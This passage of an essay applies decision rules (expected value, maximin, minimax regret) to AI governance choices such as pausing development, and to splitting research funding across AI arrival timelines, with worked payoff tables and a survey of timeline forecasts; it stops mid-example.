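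The post warns against relying on one unlikely scheme and suggests that people may need to spend most of their time looking for outs. But if success requires several steps to go right, it argues that working on one of them is reasonable even when the others look unlikely. This also makes sense under expected value, since work on one step helps only in worlds where the other steps succeed.

Several commenters thought the comparison with a card game was misleading, because a player knows which cards are left in the deck, while people working on AI do not know all their outs and could ruin one they have not noticed with a desperate move. One commenter added that an out might be that the situation is less bad than it looks, in which case ordinary careful play would do better. Another doubted that a hundred people pursuing different outs would work well together, and recalled Yudkowsky's remark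 that a person can make about one unlikely assumption before doing so becomes a bad idea. A planner who makes three independent assumptions, each with a 20 per cent chance of being true, is preparing for less than 1 per cent of possible futures.

### Worst cases and regret in the debate over slowing AI

The MIRI researchers' case for a halt does not require such unlikely assumptions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four ways the world could respond to advanced AI. Countries could build the means to stop dangerous development and later halt it; the United States could race for control through a national project; governments could continue to regulate lightly; or rival countries could hold each other back by threatening sabotage.

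| Response | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Bad lock-in" means that harmful values or conditions become permanent, as under a stable global dictatorship. Barnett and Scher conclude that every response except the halt carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. Their rule is close to satisficing, since they reject any option riskier than they are willing to accept.

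On these ratings alone, the halt dominates the other three responses, so any sensible rule would select it. But Barnett and Scher separately note that a halt would be difficult to put into practice, would delay AI's benefits, and is not a complete strategy. The "low" ratings presumably apply to a halt that countries keep to, so the table won't persuade anyone who doubts that they would. The proposal to build an off switch first is easier to support, because countries could develop the technical and legal means to stop AI development without yet agreeing to use them, and the monitoring involved would also help against terrorism.

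Other arguments for caution come closer to maximin. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a legal case for regulation from the precautionary principle, which lawyers have extended from the environment to public health and dangerous technologies. *From cluelessness to clarity with a different question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes choosing the least bad outcome when nobody can foresee the effects of pausing AI or continuing to develop it. Both favour a pause only if its worst case is less bad than that of continuing, and Sunstein has warned that precautions can create hazards too.

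*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) gives conditions under which precaution follows from expected value or from minimax regret. It adds a state for surprises that nobody has listed and gives that state a weight. Under expected value, the safer option is better if its advantage in that state, multiplied by the weight, exceeds what it gives up in the listed states. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest. Suppose a government is choosing only between investing and pausing, lists "easy" and "hard" with a weight of 1 each, and gives surprises a weight of 0.1. Pausing has a largest regret of 15 in the listed states, so the government pauses if a surprise could make investing more than 150 points worse than pausing.

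Regret also enters arguments about the international treaty banning superintelligence development that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) uses the ban as a test case and compares the two possible mistakes. If governments wrongly refuse to sign, humanity goes extinct. If they wrongly halt, they lose AI's economic, military and medical benefits and risk falling behind countries that do not comply. This qualitative comparison of regrets strongly favours signing. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, people in a country that halts will still die if other countries continue, so the treaty's value depends on whether enough countries keep it.

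The forum post *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* uses minimax regret to reach the opposite conclusion. It argues that a country considering a pause cannot know how likely a rival is to cheat in secret. If the country pauses and a rival cheats and builds superintelligence first, the country permanently loses its independence. If it cheats and is caught, it faces only sanctions or a military strike. Pausing therefore carries the larger possible regret, so the post concludes that the country should cheat.

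A commenter replied that the AI might win such a race, in which case the country that cheated would lose too. The illustration below shows how much this matters.

| Strategy | Rival cheats and can control its AI | Rival complies and catches cheats | Rival complies, and a cheat's AI escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the pause | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Cheat | 50 | 40 | 0 |

With only the first two states, the largest regret is 50 for keeping the pause and 10 for cheating, so minimax regret recommends cheating. Adding the third state raises the largest regret for cheating to 50, and the two strategies tie. If losing control of AI would be worse than losing to a rival, the rule recommends keeping the pause.

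The author answered that a pause would still be impossible to verify, because outsiders cannot tell whether a rival is using its computers for safety research or for cheating, and that the most reckless countries would be the most likely to cheat. These are serious problems for a pause. But the post also claims that cheating dominates pausing, which is wrong even on its own assumptions, because a country that gets caught would have done better to comply.

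Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, looks for a slowdown that would work even under unfavourable assumptions. In the model, a leading AI company must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below about 1 per cent. It also cannot delay any advance in capability by more than 12 months, because a rival could catch up in about a year. Nobody knows how much protection a month of safety research provides, so Gan requires the company to meet both limits for every value the regulator cannot rule out. This resembles info-gap because both limits must hold even if the estimate of that protection is wrong.

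In Gan's scenario, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection, so safety research must halve the risk nearly six times. At the estimated productivity, this takes at least 17.2 months with all the company's computing power. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. If the research's true productivity is below 0.57 of the estimate, no policy can meet both the safety limit and the deadline.

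Gan's policy comes fairly close to that limit. The company first puts all its computing power into safety, then follows its original development path. Since its computing power quadruples each year, a company that starts a year late can keep up the original pace with an eighth of its computers instead of half, leaving more for safety. At the lowest productivity the policy can tolerate, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. Customers lose about 13 per cent of the value of five years of service. These figures rest on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not on measurements.

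Worst-case reasoning does not always lead to a pause either. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) considers a regulator who does not know how a company will learn about the dangers of its technology. The regulator's best guarantee against the least favourable learning process is a speed limit that adapts as evidence arrives and leaves open the option of halting later. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) found that other schemes could do far worse if the company learned in the least favourable way. *Technology Speed Limits* also calls the 2023 open letter for a pause on giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and had taught researchers a great deal. That judgement is based on how events turned out rather than on the worst-case rule, and a good outcome does not show that the risk was wise to take.

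## Whether probabilities and scenario lists for AI can be trusted

Much of the argument over a pause was about the inputs to the decision rules, namely how likely it is that alignment is out of reach and whether the list of states should include one in which the pause fails. Expected value requires probabilities that the planner has some reason to believe. Maximin and minimax regret require no probabilities, but the planner still has to decide which states to include.

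### How far the forecasts disagree

Some of the earliest dates come from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project. Its members forecast when there will be an "Automated Coder", meaning AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's news item *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). In August the group moved its forecasts slightly earlier again.

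The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record on short-term questions). Under its demanding definition, AGI is a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065.

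Sarma and colleagues also follow two longer series of forecasts. One comes from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. The other comes from the research group AI Impacts, which asked AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 when machines would be able to do every task better than people. The 2023 survey was still the latest large one in early 2026, so its answers are older than most AI systems now in use.

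| Forecasters | Milestone | Earlier median | Latest median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | Automated Coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |
| Metaculus users | AGI by the site's own criteria | About 2070 (in 2020) | About 2033 (early 2026) |
| Superforecasters on the institute's panel | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | None | 2047, if before 2100 |
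| Experts on the institute's panel | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | None | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers | Machines better at every task | 2060 (in 2022) | 2047 (in 2023) |
| AI researchers | Every occupation automatable | 2164 (in 2022) | 2116 (in 2023) |

Where the table gives an earlier figure for a series, the forecast has since moved closer to the present, though individual forecasters sometimes move their dates later. By late 2025, for example, Kokotajlo had moved his date for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030.

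Forecasters disagree partly because they are forecasting different things. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, when companies widely use it, and when it changes the economy. Factories in the United States, for example, took two to four decades to get large productivity gains from electricity. Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 and someone who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. The funder cares about transformative AI, so a forecast of an Automated Coder is only one step towards estimating p, the probability of early arrival.

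### Why nobody can check them

Rain forecasters learn within a day whether they were right, but nobody has a comparable record for AGI because it has not arrived. Older predictions are not encouraging. In a passage that Dominitz and Manski quote, Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In an analysis of 95 past predictions, which Sarma and colleagues cite, experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier failed forecasts. Forecasters also tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they were asked, although this finding comes from limited data.

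The answers also depend heavily on wording. Sarma and colleagues report that different phrasings of the same milestone move them by 10 to 15 years. The last two rows of the table are 69 years apart, even though occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that is better at every task should be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the fact that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology. But the question was about when occupations could be automated, which doesn't depend on adoption, so much of the gap is probably an effect of wording.

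The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question asks what most panelists will agree on, which may differ from what is true. This kind of question is also easy to misreport. Comments on its *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute revised its first account of the panel after a reader found an error in how it had framed such a question.

Models that calculate a date look more rigorous than surveys, but only a few exist, and a single team or person usually built each one. Sarma and colleagues found that independent researchers had not systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. The results can also be extremely sensitive to the inputs. The AI Futures Project published a simple model in August 2026 that makes this easy to see. It has three inputs, for which Kokotajlo gives these median estimates:

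- AI currently makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, which is a gain of 1 over their normal speed.
- The gain doubles every five months.
- An Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast, a gain of 19.

Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives around May 2028. But the current speed-up is disputed. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measured between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study it thinks was biased downwards, while staff at Anthropic reported an average of 4 in a survey Kokotajlo thinks was probably biased upwards. If the other two inputs stay the same, a current speed-up of 1.04 gives spring 2030 and one of 4 gives autumn 2027.

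The group also estimated the date from AI companies' revenue and from the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weaker support than three separate teams would provide, because the same people chose the inputs for each method. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland did see the simple model's results before setting his inputs for the speed-up method.

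Sarma and colleagues trust the general shift in forecasts towards earlier dates much more than any particular date, because surveys, prediction markets and models all show that shift. But these methods are less independent than their agreement suggests, because forecasters read one another's work and react to the same product releases. Sarma and colleagues also warn that people who share social networks and incentives can make the same mistakes.

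Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive can also affect when it arrives. Gordon Moore observed that computer chips improved at a steady rate, and the industry then adopted that rate as a target because each firm feared falling behind. A forecast that AI will arrive early could similarly attract the investment that makes it arrive early.

### One broad distribution, several or none

When experts disagree, Ord spreads a single distribution across their views. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) helps show how wide that distribution should be. Across all its questions, about half of the variation came from differences between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. If variation here means variance, a distribution that mixes all the experts' forecasts has about twice the variance of a typical expert's own, so it is about 1.4 times as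 wide.

To combine the experts' forecasts, however, the funder has to decide how much weight to give each one. AI researchers know the technology but have no special skill at forecasting, while superforecasters are skilled at forecasting but don't know the technology. Sarma and colleagues say there is no empirical basis for weighting one group against the other.

Dominitz and Manski discuss a similar difficulty with surveys that many people do not answer. Statisticians can put a probability distribution on how the missing answers differ from those received, but Dominitz and Manski object that there is often little credible basis for choosing one. They prefer to start with what can be concluded from the data without assumptions about the missing answers. Suppose a fifth of the researchers invited to a survey answer it, and half of those expect transformative AI by 2040. The share among all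 the researchers invited could then be anything from 10 to 90 per cent. A larger survey with the same response rate would leave the range just as wide.

The range narrows only if the analyst adds an assumption. If the share among those who did not answer is within 10 percentage points of the share among those who did, the overall figure is between 42 and 58 per cent. Dominitz and Manski advise trying assumptions of different strengths, since stronger ones give narrower but less credible ranges. A funder could build a range for p in this way, although even a perfect survey would only show what researchers believe.

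This gives the funder an answer to Greenblatt's objection that a range covering every plausible belief would run from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Dominitz and Manski suggest the word "nihilist" for someone who ignores credible information, and a funder who keeps every value of p does this. Deciding what to do with the range that remains is harder.

Suppose the funder is left with two forecasters, one who puts p at 0.1 and another who puts it at 0.55. If the funder weights them equally, p is 0.325, and field-building has the highest expected value in the timeline table, 8.1 against 7.05 for the split programme. The choice would change only if the second forecaster had more than 89 per cent of the weight, so the lack of a good basis for the weights does little harm here.

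A funder who keeps the two forecasts separate and compares each grant's lowest expected value chooses the split programme, which is worth at least 5.7, while field-building could be worth only 5.4. The split programme is worth 0.3 more than field-building if the second forecaster is right, but 2.4 less if the first is. This choice is hard to justify unless the funder has much more reason to believe the second forecaster, and in that case the funder should not weight the forecasts equally. The separate forecasts are still worth reporting, because an average would hide that one of them supports a different grant.

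A third possibility is to leave out the probabilities. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to construct scenarios instead of optimising around a date. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is, and they choose contingencies that are plausible, serious and demanding. This avoids false precision, but calling a contingency "plausible" is itself a rough judgement of probability, so planners still face the same difficulty when they draw up the list.

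### Lists that are too short or too long

Decision theorists usually take the list of states as given. Dominitz and Manski think general intelligence matters most in drawing up this list, and they describe two ways of getting it wrong.

If the list is too short, the chooser has ruled out states without good reason. Manski calls a strong belief without a credible basis "incredible certitude". Ruling out states this way can make a good strategy look dominated. For example, a funder who was sure that AI would arrive soon would use only the first column of the timeline table. The crash programme would then dominate the other three strategies, and the funder would choose it under every rule.

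If the list is too long, the chooser has ignored information that rules out some states, and a bad strategy can look undominated. For example, general capacity dominates a strategy worth 4 in "soon" and 5 in "later". If the funder adds a far-fetched state in which that strategy is worth 1 and general capacity is worth 0, general capacity no longer dominates it.

Adding a state can also change the choice among the original four options. Suppose the third state is a halt in AI development that lasts for generations. Evaluators would have no new systems to test, so general capacity is worth 0. The other payoffs in that state are also made up. The funder thinks the state has a 1 per cent chance.

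| Strategy | Soon | Later | Remote state | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Expected value without the remote state | Expected value with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 3.10 | 3.08 |
| Field-building | 0 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8.40 | 8.33 |
| General capacity | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5.70 | 5.64 |
| Split programme | 3 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 7.20 | 7.15 |

(The expected values use p = 0.3, and the 1 per cent comes from the other two states in proportion.)

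Maximin switches from general capacity to the split programme, even though the funder considers the new state very unlikely and little is at stake in it. If the split programme were worth 0.5 there instead of 2, which is the average of the two programmes it combines, maximin would choose the crash programme. A 1.5-point difference in this unlikely state would decide where the whole grant goes.

The funder still chooses the split programme under minimax regret. No strategy is more than 2 points short of the best one in the new state, so none of the largest regrets changes. A third state with higher stakes could change the choice. If general capacity were worth 7 in that state and every other strategy 0, the split programme's largest regret would rise from 5 to 7, and the funder would switch to general capacity, whose largest regret is 6.

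Under expected value the choice is the same, and the scores change by less than 0.1. The value of p at which the funder stops preferring field-building falls from 0.5 to about 0.498. Someone who left out the state would lose almost nothing, provided the 1 per cent estimate was right and the payoffs were not enormous.

The obvious remedy is to leave remote states off the list when using maximin. Dominitz and Manski point out that probabilities are an awkward way to decide which states to leave off. A state that is not on the list has a probability of zero by definition, and adding it necessarily lowers the probability of the others, so probabilities cannot be used to decide which list is better. They also accept that asking for a "credible" or "realistic" list only moves the vagueness to those words. They advise combining theory with data and removing the states that do not fit.

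Researchers studying AI have little data for that purpose, but they can find states the funder has wrongly left out. Sarma and colleagues trace the disagreement over timelines to three questions: whether larger versions of today's systems will be enough for AGI, how fast AI will improve once it reaches human level, and how fast the economy will adopt it. If each question has at least two answers, there are at least eight states.

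In one of these, AI improves very quickly inside AI companies while the rest of the economy hardly changes. Outsiders would have little warning, so monitoring could be worth much more than the 5 that general capacity gets in "soon". A list of only two arrival dates cannot represent this state, which is a realistic possibility.

It is harder to decide whether a halt in AI progress belongs on the funder's list. Sarma and colleagues mostly assume that investment and progress will continue, and they do not work out a scenario of long stagnation. But they consider the conditions for another "AI winter" plausible, such as lenders withdrawing or the public turning against the technology. A ten-year pause therefore seems to belong on the list, but a halt of several generations probably does not.

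### What would narrow the dispute

People can check forecasts about the next year or two against what happens. In April and May 2026, the institute's panel forecast METR's time horizon, which measures how long a programming task AI can complete, in the hours a skilled person would need. At an 80 per cent success rate, the time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of a new Anthropic model.

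The AI Futures Project has erred in the other direction. Its members compared events with their scenario *AI 2027* and estimated that progress had been 70 to 90 per cent as fast as they had described. They also found that China had not consolidated its AI projects as they had predicted. They made the comparison themselves and left out some older predictions. The two results suggest that the panel's forecasts of progress are too slow and the scenario's were too fast, with a very wide gap between them.

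One result is unlikely to settle much. Suppose the forecaster who put p at 0.1 gives a milestone a 30 per cent chance, and the forecaster who put it at 0.55 gives it 80 per cent. If the milestone happens, the weight on the second forecaster rises from 50 to 73 per cent and p rises from 0.325 to 0.43, so the funder still chooses field-building. After two such milestones p is just below 0.5, and it takes a third to change the funder's choice.

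Sarma and colleagues warn that even a good record of forecasting milestones might not carry over to AGI. In an earlier tournament on existential risk, superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially after months of structured discussion. More data may also leave forecasters less certain. A member of the AI Futures Project expected another year of evidence to narrow the forecast for an Automated Coder on average, but thought uncertainty "could easily go up". If progress proved slower than expected, the possible dates would spread over more years.

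Some disagreements may not respond to evidence at all. A colleague of Kokotajlo's at the AI Futures Project guessed that "a pure vibes-level difference" was the biggest reason their forecast dates for an Automated Coder differed. A useful test is to ask both people what they would forecast after a particular result. If they would then agree, the result is worth getting. If they would still disagree, they interpret the evidence differently, and more measurement will not help much. METR (2025) tried this in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how AI progress and its effects on society would change given several hypothetical findings.

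AI companies' own records may be the most useful evidence that outsiders lack. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Company researchers may have seen something that academics have not, or people who expect explosive growth may be more likely to join the companies. Sarma and colleagues want companies to share internal data on how much of their research AI does. This data would help show which explanation is right.

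The funder does not need to wait for the experts to agree, because many values of p lead to the same grant. On the timeline table's payoffs, expected value favours field-building for any p below 0.5. The institute's experts gave about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 (80 per cent of 25 per cent), so their p, the chance of AGI within five years, must be lower. Even if their median moved from 2050 to 2040, the funder would probably choose the same strategy.

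The AI Futures Project's forecasts come closer to changing the choice. Its model gave a 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. Brendan Halstead, who worked on it, lowered this to 60 per cent because he thought the model was overconfident. Both figures assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no slowdown imposed by governments or companies. With Halstead's 60 per cent, p would exceed 0.5 only if the chance that transformative AI followed by late 2031, without such a slowdown, was more than about 83 per cent. The threshold is somewhat lower if the funder also counts an Automated Coder that arrives in 2030 or 2031. A funder with these payoffs would therefore learn more from evidence about how quickly other advances follow automated programming than from another survey of when AGI will arrive.

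## Dividing effort between early and late AI arrival

The funder in the timeline table chooses among four fixed strategies, but a real funder can usually divide a budget in any proportion. Most organisations that plan for AI spread their effort over several possible arrival dates. Some may do this because they distrust their probabilities and want to be safe, but expected value can also favour a mixture. Whether it does depends mainly on how quickly each kind of work reaches diminishing returns.

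### A budget with constant returns

Suppose the funder gives a share x of the budget to work that helps only if AI arrives early, and the rest to work that helps only if it arrives late. The payoff is 3x if AI is early and 1 − x if it is late, so early work has three times the leverage. These numbers are made up for illustration. If p is the chance of early arrival, the expected value is:

3px + (1 − p)(1 − x) = (1 − p) + (4p − 1)x

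When p is above 1/4, every extra pound for early work raises this sum, so the funder spends everything on early work. When p is below 1/4, the funder spends nothing on it. At exactly 1/4, all divisions are equally good.

Under minimax regret, the funder compares each payoff with the best possible one, which is 3 if AI is early and 1 if it is late. The regret is 3 − 3x if AI is early and x if it is late. Raising x reduces the first and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. Setting 3 − 3x = x gives x = 3/4.

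Under maximin, the funder makes the lower of the two payoffs as high as possible. This also happens when the payoffs are equal, so 3x = 1 − x and x = 1/4.

| Rule | Share for early work | Payoff if early | Payoff if late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, p = 0.2 | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| Expected value, p = 0.5 | 100% | 3 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | 75% | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Maximin | 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Minimax regret and maximin both ignore probability and split the budget, but minimax regret favours early work and maximin favours late work. If AI arrives early, each pound missing from early work loses three times as much as a pound missing from late work would lose if AI arrived late. Minimax regret equalises these two possible losses, so it gives early work more of the budget. Maximin equalises results instead, and early work needs only a third as much money as late work to reach the same result.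 If early work had nine times the leverage instead of three, minimax regret would give it 90 per cent of the budget and maximin 10 per cent.

As in the timeline table, a fixed loss from early arrival would change the best split under maximin but not under minimax regret. If early arrival made the outcome 10 points worse whatever the funder did, a funder using maximin would put everything into early work.

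The economist Charles Manski, co-author of the paper on superintelligence, derived the minimax-regret division for a more general problem in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (2009). A planner must divide a population between an established treatment with known results and a new one that could be better or worse. The share for the new treatment is its possible gain over the old one, divided by the sum of its possible gain and possible loss. In the funder's problem, early work beats late work by 3 if AI is early and falls short by 1 if AI is late, so early work again gets a share of 3/(3 + 1). The formula always produces a mixture when the planner does not know which option is better.

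A range of probabilities changes the answer only under minimax regret. Suppose the funder thinks p lies between 0.2, Ord's figure for the next five years, and 0.5. At x = 1/4 the expected value is 0.75 whatever p is, and any other division does worse at one end of the range. A funder who judges each division by its lowest expected value therefore still gives early work 25 per cent. A funder who minimises the largest expected regret gives it 83 per cent, up from 75 per cent, because backing only late work gives up far more expected value at p = 0.5 than backing only early work does at p = 0.2.

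### Diminishing returns

With constant returns, a funder who splits the budget is probably not maximising expected value, because a split does so only if p is exactly 1/4. But constant returns are unrealistic for a large budget, because the first grants go to the best projects and people and later grants go to weaker ones. Suppose instead that the payoffs are 3√x and √(1 − x), so that quadrupling the money for either kind of work only doubles its payoff.

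The funder should now move money until the last pound does as much good in one place as in the other, weighted by probability. That condition is 3p/√x = (1 − p)/√(1 − x), which gives:

x/(1 − x) = (3p/(1 − p))²

If p is 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.75² = 0.5625 and x is 0.36. If p is 0.5, it is 3² = 9 and x is 0.90.

Minimax regret and maximin work as before. For minimax regret, solving 3 − 3√x = 1 − √(1 − x) gives x of about 0.71. For maximin, solving 3√x = √(1 − x) gives x = 0.10.

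| Rule | Share for early work | Payoff if early | Payoff if late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, p = 0.2 | 36% | 1.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected value, p = 0.5 | 90% | 2.85 | 0.32 |
| Minimax regret | 71% | 2.53 | 0.53 |
| Maximin | 10% | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Every rule now recommends a mixture, so choosing one does not show that a funder has rejected expected value. A funder who gives early work 71 per cent could be using minimax regret, or could be maximising expected value with about a 35 per cent chance of early arrival. One who gives it 10 per cent could be using maximin, or could be maximising expected value with a 10 per cent chance of early arrival.

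The rules respond differently to new evidence about when AI will arrive. If a funder using expected value lowers p, the probability of early arrival, from 0.2 to 0.1, the share for early work falls from 36 to 10 per cent. A funder using minimax regret or maximin changes nothing, because those rules do not use p.

### Hedging towards short timelines

Forethought's essay on broad timelines recommends focusing "somewhat more on short timelines than the raw probabilities would warrant", and calls this hedging against AI arriving while the world is least prepared. Expected value gives much the same advice once the planner counts leverage, although the word "hedging" suggests the caution of minimax regret.

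The phrase implies that probabilities alone would justify a particular division of effort, presumably 20 per cent for a date with a 20 per cent chance. Maximizing expected value leads to that division only when leverage is equal and returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of effort adds the same amount. The table below gives the best share for early work under three kinds of returns.

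| Returns | Equal leverage, p = 0.2 | Early leverage three times higher, p = 0.2 | Early leverage three times higher, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Square root | 6% | 36% | 90% |
| Logarithmic | 20% | 43% | 75% |

In the logarithmic row, each share is the probability multiplied by leverage, rescaled so that the shares add up to 100 per cent. Multiplier uses the same calculation to turn 15 per cent for the years before 2029 into 44 per cent, and adds that the AI safety field's actual division of effort may not be far from its weighted figures. That comparison makes sense if returns are roughly logarithmic. With square-root returns, a planner who gives early arrival a 20 per cent chance should spend more than 20 per cent of the effort on it only if early work has more than twice the leverage of late work.

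So a planner can favour short timelines beyond their probability without being cautious. Asking how the planner would divide effort if leverage were equal can show which reasoning they rely on. Under expected value, the share for early work would then fall to 20 per cent or less at p = 0.2, while under minimax regret it would fall only to half. If late work had the greater leverage, as MacAskill and Taylor suspect for efforts to improve a future without takeover, weighting by leverage would tilt the budget towards long timelines.

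The leverage argument goes back at least to *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The report compared safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years with work for AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. At the time, almost everyone thought AI was much more likely to arrive in the later period.

Cotton-Barratt assumed logarithmic returns because nobody knew how difficult AI safety was, even to within a factor of ten. If each doubling of total effort is equally likely to be the one that solves the problem, an extra researcher matters in inverse proportion to how much effort the problem will receive overall. Early arrival leaves less time for effort to build up, so each researcher counts for more. Colleagues at the institute supplied the estimates, and the medians were:

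- Early arrival is 0.22 times as likely as late arrival.
- Work done now is 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, because its circumstances are easier to foresee.
- The late problem will receive 10 times as much total effort.

Multiplying these makes extra work on early arrival about 3.3 times as valuable as extra work on late arrival. A second model assumed that work attracts more work, so that a 1 per cent increase in effort today keeps the total 1 per cent higher for good. The value of extra work then depends on how much people have already done on each problem. The median estimate was that they had done three times as much on late arrival. Early work was therefore 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as valuable as late work, which makes late work about 1.5 times as valuable as early work.

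Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay between them, but the inputs were too uncertain to say much more. In the first model, the lowest estimates of the inputs make early work 0.12 times as valuable as late work, and the highest make it 153 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that both kinds of work were worth doing and that early arrival deserved more attention than it was getting.

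That early period ends in 2035, and Ord's median is 2038, so early arrival is no longer a remote possibility. If the two periods were equally likely and the other medians had not changed, early work would be favored in both models, by 15 to 1 and 3 to 1. The other medians probably have changed, since many more people now work on AI safety.

Cotton-Barratt also described a kind of regret that favours the opposite choice to minimax regret. If someone gives early arrival a 1 per cent chance and spends twenty years preparing for it, the work will look wasted in 99 cases out of 100. People hate looking silly, so they may avoid such work even when its expected value is high. A funder who fears a foolish-looking grant and one who computes the largest possible loss could both say they are minimising regret, but would divide the budget quite differently.

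### One person and a whole community

A community faces diminishing returns because it is large enough to use up the best opportunities, but one person is not. Suppose a researcher supplies a thousandth of all the effort in the square-root example, and the community gives 36 per cent of its effort to early work. If the researcher works only on early arrival, this lowers the value of further early work by only about 0.14 per cent. The researcher therefore faces nearly constant returns and, under expected value, should put all their effort where an extra hour does the most good.

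Where that is depends on what everyone else is doing. Suppose p is 0.2:

| Community's share for early work | Value of extra early work compared with extra late work | Best choice for one person |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 times | Early work |
| 36% | Equal | Either |
| 50% | 0.75 times | Late work |

Someone who puts p at 0.35 would want the community's share to be about 72 per cent instead of 36. The two would give a newcomer different advice only if the current share lay between those figures. A newcomer can therefore gain more from knowing how the community already divides its effort than from a better forecast.

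Nobody seems to have measured how effort is currently divided between early and late arrival, though Delaney suggests that someone should. Ord's impression is that governments and academics do too little about early arrival, while people who already work on AI's risks hedge strongly against it and may even be betting on it. A commenter on the forum copy of Forethought's essay disagreed, arguing that the field does too much alignment research and too little to delay AI's arrival. The commenter also thought that research on AI's other problems usually assumes long timelines without explaining how anyone would solve those problems if AI arrives early.

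A community of specialists can thus divide its effort well between early and late AI arrival even if no member does. Delaney also argues for specialising because people differ in what they can do. Staff at leading AI developers and people in key government posts should concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all hold the same forecast. A student has little to offer within two years but may be senior in fifteen. The best timeline to focus on also depends on the work. Policy inside AI companies can matter almost at once, American government policy matters on nearly any timeline, and Chinese domestic policy matters more on medium and long ones.

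People who specialise by comparing notes could overshoot if a thousand of them look at the same figures, conclude that work on early arrival is short of effort, and all move to it at once. Large funders are better placed to prevent this because they can see more of the field and their own grants change how it divides its effort.

Manski gives a starker example of a mixture that only a community can choose. Everyone in a town has caught a fatal disease, "x-pox". One of two treatments cures it, but nobody knows which. Taking both is fatal, so a patient can take only one and either lives or dies. A health agency can give each treatment to half the town, which guarantees that half survive, or give everyone the same treatment and risk losing them all.

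Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for giving everyone the same treatment or for splitting the town evenly between the two. Minimax regret recommends the even split. Expected value is indifferent if the treatments are equally likely to work and each life counts the same. But if losing the whole town is more than twice as bad as losing half, because nobody would be left to rebuild it, expected value also favours the split, even though each patient's chance of survival is 50 per cent either way.

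Some decisions about AI do not allow a mixture of options. Manski notes that governments could try different carbon policies in different places, but everyone would share the resulting climate. A pause on AI development is similar, because if only half the world paused, the risk could remain almost unchanged.

### Work that pays in both states

The funder could also back work that is useful whenever AI arrives. Let each unit of the budget spent on it pay c in both states, and go back to constant returns. The fixed mixture with x = 1/4 already guarantees 0.75, so general work has to pay more than 0.75 to be worth including. At c = 0.9:

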